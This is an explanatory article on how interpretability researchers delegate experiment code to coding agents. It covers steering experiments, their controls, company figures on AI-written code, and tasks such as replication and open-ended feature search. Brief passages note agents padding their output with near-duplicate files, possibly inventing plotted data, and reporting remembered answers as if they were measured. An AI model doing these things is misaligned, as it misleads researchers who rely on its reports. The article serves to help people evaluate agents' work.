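# What interpretability researchers report about using coding agents

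## Interpretability experiments and the agents that write them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A trained language model or image generator is a very large set of numbers, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of those rules through experiments in which they run the model on chosen inputs, record its intermediate computations, and change part of the computation to see what happens. Nearly all of this work is programming, and much of it is experiment code, written to answer one question and perhaps never run again. Many researchers now say they hand a good part of this work to coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and revise code over many steps on a person's instruction. How much to trust a result produced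 this way depends on what the experiment consists of and which parts of it can go wrong unnoticed.

### What the experiments measure and change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations, which every layer updates in turn. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes this list as a shared memory that each layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the list instead of overwriting it, a researcher can read it after any layer, and can also add something to it and let the remaining layers process the result.

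A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as legal language. A single entry in the model's list of activations rarely corresponds to one property. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties than the list has entries, so it represents each property as a direction, which is a particular mixture of many entries. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to recover these directions. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a stock that typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the list has entries. Somebody then names a direction by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

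In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) while keeping some of their parts at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on how interpretable their features looked and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model. On artificial data, where the true features were known, three of four SAE designs reproduced the activations fairly well but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in the more realistic of two tests.

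A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. As Zhang and colleagues put it, "Decodability is not causality": a high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour by changing parts of its computation. In ablation, they remove a part, usually by setting an activation to zero or to its average, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. In patching, they replace an activation with one from a different input. In steering, they add a chosen vector (a list of numbers of the same size as the activations) to change what the model does. The most common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another. This is a good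 example experiment because it is short and almost every step involves a decision that is easy to miss.

### A steering experiment, step by step

The idea for the following example comes from *You and Your Research Agent*, which Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2025. That piece shows an agent taking the difference between activations for smiling and frowning faces in the image generator Flux and adding it to new images. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

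| Step | What the code does | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the inputs | Loads 500 prompts for smiling faces and 500 for frowning faces | Whether the two sets differ in anything besides the expression |
| Collect activations | Runs all 1,000 prompts and saves 3,000 numbers for each from layer 20 | Which layer to read |
| Subtract the means | Averages each set and takes *v* = smiling average − frowning average; *v* has length 8 | Almost nothing; this is arithmetic |
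| Steer | Generates 200 new faces, replacing the activations *a* at layer 20 with *a* + *v* | How hard to push, and on which new prompts |
| Run the controls | Generates the same 200 faces with no vector, and again with a random vector of length 8 | Which rival explanation the control has to exclude |
| Score | Counts smiles with an image classifier | What counts as a smile, and how big a difference counts as success |

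Suppose 60 of the 200 faces smile with no vector, 64 with the random vector and 150 with *v*. This suggests that *v* carries something about smiling, but whether that conclusion is correct depends almost entirely on the right-hand column.

The first possible problem is in the prompts. If many of the smiling prompts describe weddings and many of the frowning ones describe funerals, *v* also contains bright light, flowers and white cloth. Adding *v* produces wedding pictures, and people in wedding pictures smile. The count is still 150, and the script contains no errors.

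The choice of layer can matter just as much. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes derail, took its vector from layer 40 because a probe's accuracy had levelled off there and half the network remained to act on the added vector. The study made the vector from half of its 100 items and tested it on the other half. Such care seems warranted, since *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks the standard vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding it produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

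A change in the total number of smiles can hide opposite changes in individual faces. A rise from 60 smiles to 150 could mean that 90 faces gained a smile and none lost one or, much more strangely, that 110 gained one and 20 lost one. This is a real concern, since *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which 30 to 50% of inputs moved the opposite way from the one intended. The gap between the two averages is not a good substitute for the count, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of that gap and the strength of the steering effect.

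Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same size to show that the steering vector represents what its label suggests. The comparison addresses the objection that any push of that size would have changed the result. The objection is fair, because random vectors can also have sizeable effects. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B, an open language model, less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the truth. The vector moved their score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions moved it that far, but one in twenty moved it by about 2.35 or more, over half as far.

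Random directions are a weak control, however. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the steering vector, so they have little to do with smiles, weddings or anything else in the prompts. Luo and colleagues therefore built stricter controls from the same pairs of examples. For each pair, they chose at random which example to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences to get a control vector. Four of 320 such controls outperformed the real vector, so the comparison missed the threshold the team had set in advance (p = 0.016, when they required less than 0.01). But all four pointed largely the same way as the real vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction, so it's debatable how much this failure shows. Luo and colleagues kept the negative verdict and recommend publishing the overlap alongside it.

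Matching random vectors to the steering vector by length is one choice among several, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues matched theirs by how much each one changed the model's output on unrelated text. Researchers must also choose how many random vectors to use. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each scaled to the steering vector's length, while Luo and colleagues found that 100 were too few for the test they had planned. A competent researcher could defend several different versions of the smiling-face experiment, and these would not all give the same answer.

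### What a coding agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model's output contains a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result to the model. In Seer, an open-source library for interpretability work with agents, the scaffold is called the harness and is separate from the sandbox where the model under study runs.

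Given the smiling-face task, an agent would probably start by reading the project files to learn how to load the image generator. It writes a script to save the activations and runs it. The script stops with an error because it expected 4,096 numbers per image and layer 20 outputs 3,000. The agent reads the error, changes the line and reruns the script, which now produces the averages. It then adds the vector, generates the faces, counts the smiles, draws a chart and writes a paragraph reporting that steering works. marimo, which makes a programming notebook (a document that holds code, results and text), describes the same cycle in its product: the agent writes and runs code, inspects the results and commits its work as notebook cells.

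Letting an agent run code and fix it works well when the computer reports the error. A size mismatch, for example, stops the script with an error that points to a line, but the script runs normally even if too many of the prompts are about weddings. The agent might notice that problem if it looks at the pictures and thinks to ask about them, but this takes judgement, as it would for a person.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes competing explanations of what a feature responds to and repeatedly tests them against targeted control prompts. A second loop writes sets of prompts and searches the model for candidate features. The agent therefore also does much of the work in the right-hand column of the table.

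### Developer agents and experimenter agents

Goodfire describes this difference with the terms "developer agent" and "experimenter agent". A developer agent builds or fixes software, which should be efficient, robust and easy to maintain. An experimenter agent runs an experiment to find something out. The completed experiment and its conclusion should be valid and informative, but the code may be discarded afterwards.

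The distinction between writing software and running experiments depends more on the task than on the product. Goodfire uses agents for both, and it based an autonomous version of its own experimenter on the developer kit for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same researcher might ask for a faster way to store activations, which calls for software, and later ask whether the smile vector works, which calls for a conclusion. In October 2025 Goodfire judged that most agents were built for software requests. Far more training data exists on writing good software than on running good experiments, more customers want software, and the benchmarks developers use to measure agents mostly score software tasks.

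Goodfire has a commercial interest in the distinction, because it now sells an experimenter agent. The agent is part of its Silico platform and "plans and runs experiments", according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer. But the part of the distinction that bears on review follows from what a software test is, so it doesn't depend on Goodfire's claims.

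A software test runs a program on an input whose correct output is already known and compares the two outputs. When a developer agent breaks something, a test fails, and the agent can keep revising until every test passes. Passing tests don't guarantee good software, but tests catch many errors before a person has to look. In research, Goodfire writes, "there is no such verifiable reward". Researchers run the experiment on the 200 faces because nobody knows beforehand how many should smile. The agent therefore has no outside signal for whether its answer is right, or for whether a null result is a finding or a reason to try again.

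An experiment can also be wrong and still run without an error, and researchers most need to look for this kind of mistake in agents' work. In the smiling-face example, a common way to make the random control vector is to draw each of its 3,000 entries from a standard bell curve, which gives a vector about 55 long. The script should then shrink it to a length of 8. If it doesn't, the control pushes the model nearly seven times as hard as *v* does. The images may well dissolve into noise, in which the classifier finds no smiles. The script still finishes normally, and the chart looks better than it would with the correct control, showing 150 smiles against 0 instead of 150 against 64.

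A simple check would catch this one. A script can confirm that two vectors have the same length, or that steering at strength zero leaves the output unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a zero-strength run similarly, to measure any drift between the copy of the model under study and the copy that had produced the original responses. An agent can write such checks and run them inside its loop, which gives an experiment some of the protection that tests give software.

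They protect the middle column of the table. The right-hand column often has no written standard to check against, even in work by people. *Position* (2026), an audit of the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, cites a study by Wang and colleagues that patched ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in the small language model GPT-2, but did not state that the circuit it found accounts for every causal path to the behaviour. Similarly, an agent's script shows which prompts and which control it used, but seldom why they should be enough, so a reviewer also has to read the prompts and look at the faces.

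## How much of the code agents write, and who says so

How often a reviewer faces this problem depends on how much experiment code agents write. The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has an interpretability team, but they cover the whole company rather than that team alone. Goodfire's statements relate more closely to interpretability but contain no percentages. Both companies sell agents, so they gain if readers believe that agents already do much of the work.

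### Anthropic's merged code

The figure people usually quote comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026. It reports that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the piece that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

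To get the 80% figure, Anthropic counted the lines merged to production, meaning those added to the shared code its systems run on, and attributed as many as it could to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution method has gaps and because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code, which no person typed either. Anthropic doesn't tie the figure to one model, but its charts for the same months include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which staff could use before its release.

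The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about the same piece. That figure also comes from Anthropic, but it is a public estimate by the company's leaders and includes scripts and experimental code. If both figures were exact, Claude would have to write more than 90% of the scripts and experimental code to raise the average from about 80% to 90%. This would be the closest thing to a figure for experiment code at Anthropic, but it would be unreliable because the gaps in the 80% count could explain some or all of the difference.

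Company-wide averages also don't show the large differences between people and projects. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of Anthropic's code. The figure for Claude Code was about 90%, and Boris Cherny, who leads that product, said AI wrote all of his code.

People may still write code even when agents write most of it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's whole output in 2024 (0.2 × 8 = 1.6). If Claude wrote 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times that output. The amount of code that didn't come from Claude may therefore be about the same as before, although some of it is auto-generated, and one Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. Some of the growth is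 work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer overseeing it estimated would have taken a person four years.

### What a company-wide share leaves out

The company-wide average doesn't show how much Anthropic's interpretability team uses agents, because the team could use them far more or far less than the rest of the company without changing the average much. Suppose the team produces 2 of every 100 merged lines and Claude writes 82 of the 100 (both numbers are invented). Claude's share of everyone else's code would be 83.7% (82 of 98 lines) if the team wrote its two lines by hand, and 81.6% (80 of 98) if Claude wrote both.

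Much interpretability code may never be counted because it is never merged into production. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam describes a colleague's experiment on a question from WeirdChat, the research lab Transluce's collection of prompts that reliably get strange answers from language models. The person asking has had four drinks, everyone else at the party has had eight, and models tend to agree that the person should drive. The colleague traced the answer to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and corrected it by steering the neuron upwards. The useful result is the neuron and the effect of changing it, which a researcher could find using only code in a notebook.

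Counting the notebooks as well would help, but lines are a poor unit for experiments. If an agent writes 58 of the 60 lines in the smiling-face script and the researcher then changes the lines that set the layer and load the prompts, the agent has written 97% of the code even though the researcher made two of the most important decisions. Agents can also inflate the count. Goodfire found that agents working with scripts often wrote a near-duplicate of an existing file instead of editing it. Three versions of one analysis roughly triple the number of agent-written lines without adding an experiment.

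### Work that Claude "leads"

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure that doesn't depend on lines of code. It sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of each task AI does, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the levels run from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

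Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It put none of the work it measured at AL5. The 26% figure appears in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. This is a different figure from the leaders' estimate that Claude writes 90% of the code, though the two are easy to confuse. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* described the 90% as work done in collaboration. Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* both count the 26% that Claude leads as part of that figure, which leaves a little over 64% for collaboration alone.

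Neither percentage measures the share of code Claude writes. If a researcher directs every step of a steering experiment while Claude types every line, the task belongs at AL3 and doesn't count toward the 26%. Claude might also lead a task that needs hardly any code, such as sorting through old results.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the rating. These records show who did the work only if somebody wrote that down. Someone reporting that a steering run succeeded, for instance, might not mention who chose the layer or wrote the script. The score could also rise because staff started describing their work with agents in more detail. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

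Mint gives no model version for the index. Anthropic's staff may well have been using models unavailable to outsiders, since The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes several unreleased internal models, one of which finished training in July. The 26% may therefore not apply to researchers using the public version of Claude.

According to the same disclosure, in a sample week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part it classed as AI-driven. If the AI-driven part is a subset of the whole, computing power used for safety was about twice as likely as the average to go to AI-driven work. This suggests that safety researchers, who would normally include the interpretability team, are not behind their colleagues in using agents. The evidence is thin,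 because large training runs use enormous amounts of computing power whether or not an agent is involved, which could lower the AI-driven share for other teams, and because the figures measure computing power rather than code written.

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has focused on how fast its models improve, rather than how much of its code agents write. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks to estimate that pace. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which suggests that companies don't always exaggerate.

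In Patel's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sholto Douglas described the halting early progress of software-engineering agents and asked Trenton Bricken, a colleague who works on interpretability at Anthropic, whether he was experimenting with them. Bricken replied, "Yeah, absolutely." He was speaking only about his own experiments, about a year before the 80% figure, and gave no number. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people across its research teams, but it asked how much more they produced with Claude, not how much of their code Claude wrote.

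### Goodfire before and after Silico

Goodfire, a company whose main business is interpretability, wrote in October 2025, "Every one of our researchers and engineers leverages AI tools daily." But "AI tools" is broader than coding agents, and would include a chatbot that someone asks one question a day. Goodfire mentions Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and its own experimenter agent, Scribe. The models include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both now well over a year old.

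Other remarks in the same piece suggest that use was uneven. Goodfire expected some members of any team to be keener on agents than others, and it advised against forcing the tools on people who saw no results after a proper trial. It also said that working with agents shifts a researcher's time towards planning, supervising and reviewing, more so with developer agents than with experimenter agents. If so, agents had changed software work at Goodfire more than they had changed experiments, so "daily" use may not mean that agents wrote most of the experiment code.

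Goodfire had less to gain from praising agents then than it does now. It gave away the notebook tool it described, and it earned money from research contracts, some worth seven figures, with large companies, according to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. In 2026 it began selling Silico, which had started as an internal tool. Balsam estimates that the monthly subscription includes enough credit for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Customers can spend the credit on the agents or on computing power. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

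Balsam's most direct statement about code is in his interview about the launch, where he says, "I handwrite very little." He still edits code himself when that is faster. But he is the company's chief technology officer, and he was discussing how coding agents have changed programming in general. He goes on to say that he wants the same change in research, and later argues that research crossed a similar threshold within the past few months.

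Balsam also describes a one-day hackathon at Goodfire, where staff set agents to work on experiments that ran all day. The results included classifiers that detect biological risks in protein models, an audio model that Balsam considers the best of its size, and a new type of featurizer, which extracts features from a model as an SAE does. Balsam calls this autonomous research steered by people, and it's hard to see how a team could do so much in a day if people typed most of the code. The hackathon is better evidence about experiment code than the statement about daily use, but it's one day's work, chosen by the person selling the product, and only the featurizer is plainly interpretability work.

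Balsam says that Goodfire's researchers personally wrote every skill, prompt and tool in Silico. A skill is a set of instructions that the agent can use for a particular kind of task. He credits this work for what users call Silico's better research taste. If he is right, counting lines of code would miss some of the researchers' most valuable writing, because much of it is instructions in English.

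### Researchers elsewhere

Cameron Berg, an early outside user of Silico, used it to run an interpretability experiment in which he inserted concepts into a model's activations and asked the model about them. The model apparently couldn't tell whether anything had been inserted, but it answered accurately when he asked what the concept was. Labenz and Balsam describe the project as a success for Silico but don't say how much of the code Berg wrote or changed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system for explaining features is similar evidence from published research. Both examples show that agents can do experiments of this kind, but they don't show that most researchers use agents for them.

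Transluce offers tools for examining what agents have done. Its measurement of coding sessions is evidence about how well agents work, not about how much of an interpretability lab's code they write.

Figures from outside the leading AI companies were much lower at the start of 2026. Fortune's January report cites a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub at about 29% in the United States and lower elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% for his company in April 2025. Interpretability researchers usually write in Python, so the GitHub figure is at least as relevant to an independent researcher as Anthropic's 80%. But it is old for this subject, and finished functions on GitHub aren't a sample of experiments either.

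Agents probably write much of the experiment code at Goodfire, and it would be surprising if Anthropic's interpretability team had stayed far behind its colleagues. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, from which we can infer little about a university group with a small budget. The table lists the support each claim provides on its own.

| Claim and date | Whose work | What the claim counts | Does it support "agents write much interpretability experiment code"? |
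|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | The whole company | Lines merged to production | Weakly; it may omit notebooks and gives no figure for interpretability |
| Anthropic's leaders: 90% or more, cited June 2026 | The whole company | An estimate that includes scripts and experimental code | Somewhat; it covers the right kind of code, but not by team |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D, August 2026 | AI research and development across the company | Work at AL4, as Anthropic's models rated it | Weakly; it measures control of tasks, not authorship of code |
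| Bricken, in Patel's interview, 2025 | One interpretability researcher at Anthropic | Whether he was trying agents | No; it shows use, with no amount |
| Goodfire: everyone uses AI tools daily, October 2025 | All researchers and engineers at an interpretability company | People who use any AI tool | Weakly; the people are right, but the amount is missing |
| Balsam, to The Cognitive Revolution: "I handwrite very little", 2026 | One executive at Goodfire | His own impression of his coding | Somewhat; he doesn't separate experiments from software |
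| Balsam: a day of autonomous experiments, 2026 | Goodfire's team at one hackathon | Selected results | Yes, for that day; most of the results he lists aren't plainly interpretability |

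## Which interpretability tasks researchers hand to agents

Researchers report giving agents tasks that range from loading a model, where a mistake usually stops the script, to looking for something interesting inside it, where the agent has to work out what would count as a result. The table orders the tasks by how much judgement they need, using variations on the smiling-face experiment as examples.

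| Task | Example | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | Load the image generator, save its layer-20 activations, draw a chart | Very little, if a script confirms that the saved numbers come from layer 20 |
| A known method on a new model | Make a smile vector for a different image generator | Which layer to use now, and whether the old prompts suit the new model |
| Replication | Rebuild another team's steering result from their paper | Whether a different answer comes from a bug, a detail missing from the paper or a mistake in it |
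| Sweeps and follow-ups | Try 40 layers at 10 strengths each, then see whether the best setting works on cartoons | Whether the best of 400 settings is good or just lucky |
| Open-ended search | "Find interesting directions in this model" | What is interesting, whether it's new, and when to stop |

### Known methods on new models

Infrastructure code, such as code that saves a model's activations, is the easiest work to hand over because it is quick to check. A researcher can recompute a few activations and compare them with the saved ones. Most of the examples researchers choose to publish need more judgement, including all four that Goodfire gives of its experimenter agent, Scribe.

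For the smiling-face experiment on Flux, Goodfire gave the agent only a minimal description of the task, which was inspired by a published paper. The agent completed the task and returned what Goodfire calls a "useful poster-like output". Goodfire uses the example to argue that agents need tools for looking at images, since an agent that can't see the faces can't tell a smile from a distortion. Goodfire's account doesn't mention a random control vector or a count of smiles, so it shows that the agent could follow the method, but not how strong the effect was or whether the vector encoded anything besides the expression.

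In another example, Goodfire's agent had to locate the sets of neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite digits of pi. It ran the experiment and returned the results with an analysis of how redundantly the model stores the digits. Researchers usually approach such a question through ablation, switching off a group of neurons and checking whether the model still continues 3.14159 correctly. If it does, either those neurons weren't involved or others can take over from them, and researchers have to ablate further combinations to find out which. They also have to decide what else to test, because if switching off a group also stops GPT-2 from counting to twenty, the group probably isn't a store for pi.

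An agent may not need special preparation for this kind of work. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan said that researchers can tell Claude Code or Gemini to find a certain circuit in a certain model, and "It will go out and do it." (A circuit is a set of a model's components that together carry out a computation.) Tan was describing the agents as shipped, without tools built for interpretability. He also thought that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents. His claim is plausible for familiar types of circuit, but a researcher who gives that instruction has already chosen the behaviour to explain and the model to study, which are two of the main decisions.

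### Replications, sweeps and follow-ups

Replication is an attractive task for agents because their results can be compared with the paper's. Goodfire released a suite of interpretability tasks drawn from several papers, and an open-source version of the notebook tool its agents use. The tasks include finding circuits, analysing linear probes and detecting universal neurons, which behave alike in separately trained copies of a model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists a community-built harness, still in beta, for replicating interpretability papers.

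Goodfire warns that its tasks "aren't formal benchmarks". It hasn't audited them rigorously, and an agent's performance can vary for reasons unrelated to interpretability, such as trouble following the required output format. An agent might find the right neuron but lose credit for writing the answer as a sentence instead of a number. Goodfire still finds the suite useful as a rough signal of how agents handle such problems. That seems reasonable, but a researcher couldn't use a score on the suite to predict how often an agent would be correct on a new problem. The tasks also come from published papers, which the agent's underlying model may have been trained on.

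Parameter sweeps are easy to start, but their results need careful interpretation. Suppose a sweep tests 400 settings and none has any real effect. If the researcher accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 20 settings will still look successful. An agent can avoid this problem by testing the best setting on new prompts, if the researcher held some out of the sweep.

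Goodfire says that researchers often start several experiments in parallel just after a first one succeeds. It has found that models propose "surprisingly high-quality" follow-ups when they reflect on the initial results. Follow-ups suit agents because the code already runs, the prompts exist and the researcher knows roughly what an effect looks like. But any mistakes in the first experiment carry over. For example, if a vector thought to represent smiles actually represents weddings, five follow-ups using the same prompts could all succeed and make the wrong conclusion look well supported.

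Parallel runs also help when nobody knows which approach will work. Goodfire recommends giving several agents the same open-ended question, since one useful insight can justify the whole effort. It also treats agreement between the agents as a kind of replication. If the agents run on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups, because they may well share the model's tendencies and what it learned from the literature.

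### Open-ended search

Goodfire's most ambitious example involves Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of over 100,000 species. Goodfire wanted to see how an early version of Scribe would break down a very open question and how long it would run. It gave the agent an SAE trained on Evo 2's activations, a dataset containing the *E. coli* genome, and example code for loading and using Evo 2. It asked the agent to "find interesting SAE features" that matched something biologists already have a name for.

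The agent returned several features and a detailed figure. One row of the figure shows feature 2812 responding to stretches of DNA that code for ribosomal RNA, a main component of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that led Evo 2's development, had already found this feature and reported it in the Evo 2 preprint. Goodfire was surprised, and wrote that the agent had "(re)discovered" it.

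The brackets are justified because information about the feature had been public for months. The preprint came out in February 2025 and has since appeared in *Nature* (Cowing, *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code*, 2026). On 20 February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* already listed ribosomal RNA among the concepts the model had learned to identify. Anyone can browse features that match known genomic concepts in Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* and download the paper's SAE from Hugging Face's *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* page. Goodfire published the agent's result in October 2025 and doesn't say when the run took place or which language model the agent used.

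The agent probably measured what it reported rather than simply reciting the number 2812. The preprint's discussion of the ribosomal feature doesn't give its number, which readers have to get from a figure. The agent's own figure also plots the feature's activity along the genome, which required running the model unless the agent invented the data.

The agent could have looked for a ribosomal feature because it remembered from the preprint that an SAE trained on Evo 2 has one. It could equally have relied on textbook biology, since a bacterial genome has only a few well-known kinds of region and ribosomal RNA genes are among them. Goodfire counts this sort of knowledge as a strength of agents, pointing out that a machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in Evo 2 behaving differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, whereas an agent recognises the three signals that end a gene's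 protein-coding stretch. The agent's search was open-ended, but people had chosen the SAE and the genome, and the preprint had already shown the feature in that genome, *E. coli*.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, show how a researcher could distinguish what an agent measured from what it remembered. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of six published circuits. They also asked Claude, without having it run any experiments, what it knew about one of them, a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies who receives something in sentences like "John gave a drink to". Claude listed the circuit's attention heads by layer and number and described what each one does. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. A reviewer reading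 only the agent's output could easily have missed that the model knew the answer.

Haklay and colleagues then spoiled the evidence by degrees. They replaced each experimental result with a mixture,

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

so that α = 0 leaves the evidence intact and α = 1 makes it pure noise. If the agent had relied on memory alone, its accuracy should have stayed about the same throughout. Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α rose above 0.7, so the agent must have been using the experiments. The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Memory may have filled the gaps, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

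The same idea would be easy to apply to Evo 2 by renumbering the SAE's features at random before the run. An agent that measures activations would then report the ribosomal feature under its new number, while an agent that remembers would still favour 2812. To test whether the agent expected ribosomal RNA, a researcher could shift the gene labels to the wrong places along the genome and see whether it still claimed a match. Goodfire reports no test of this kind, so its example is good evidence that an agent can carry out a search with a known answer, but weaker evidence that it can find something nobody knew.

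The remaining example also came from a test run, in which Goodfire says Scribe identified an eigenvector that could be used to prune weights from a vision transformer, an image-processing network, to reduce unwanted memorisation. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Pruning means removing part of a model's weights, in this case apparently a part that the eigenvector picks out. Goodfire calls the result "surprisingly useful" but doesn't say what instructions or code the agent received. An agent told to examine eigenvectors has a much easier job than one told to reduce memorisation. Goodfire published *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* a month later, which suggests that its own researchers were already working on the problem. A reviewer would also want to know how the pruned model did on new images, since deleting enough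 weights from any network will reduce memorisation.

Goodfire describes the four examples as "representative" but doesn't say how many runs it chose them from or how many failed. Its surprise at two of them suggests that those two were better than usual. Collecting four publishable results would take about 20 runs if one run in five succeeds, but only five if four in five do. The published examples would look the same either way, though the difference matters a great deal to a researcher planning a week's work. Tests that give agents whole research questions and count the failures are better for estimating the success rate.

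### The decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

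The study covers general users. Scientists were among the larger occupational groups, but Anthropic doesn't report on interpretability researchers separately. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which would include many experiments that run unattended. Its division between planning and execution is less reassuring for research than it may seem for software. In the smiling-face experiment, the choice between layer 20 and layer 30 is a single number in a script, so a classifier might well count it as execution. It might do the same with the wording of the prompts. A researcher could therefore make every planning decision and still leave the agent to make the choices the conclusion depends on.

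Users who knew more about the task succeeded more often. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise at the task, from novice to expert, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required both a judgement that the user got what they wanted and hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

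Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value, which makes it less likely that experts succeeded more often only because they chose easier tasks. But the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, so a user who asks for tests looks more expert and is also more likely to end up with the passing tests that count as success. Some of the relationship could come from this overlap. A flawed experiment could also count as a success. A steering script with too many weddings in its prompts can run, satisfy its author and end in a commit, and would probably be rated a verified success.

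*The Land and the Edge*, an essay written about a year after the release of Claude Code, describes a similar division in one researcher's own work. The researcher gives an agent a repository, instructions and a dataset, then lets it run experiments, analyse the results and write them up. The researcher is comfortable delegating work on established ground, such as extending a method, replicating a result or applying an idea to a different dataset, and meanwhile plans the next experiment. At the edge of what is known, the researcher still has to identify the right question and judge whether an answer is new. Even on established ground, the researcher supplies the context and validates the results.

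The essay gives one person's impression, doesn't say that the work is interpretability, and was written with help from Claude Code. But the impression fits Goodfire's examples fairly well. People chose the question in all of them, including the open-ended one, and recognizing feature 2812 as a rediscovery took someone who knew the preprint.

### Systems that return an explanation

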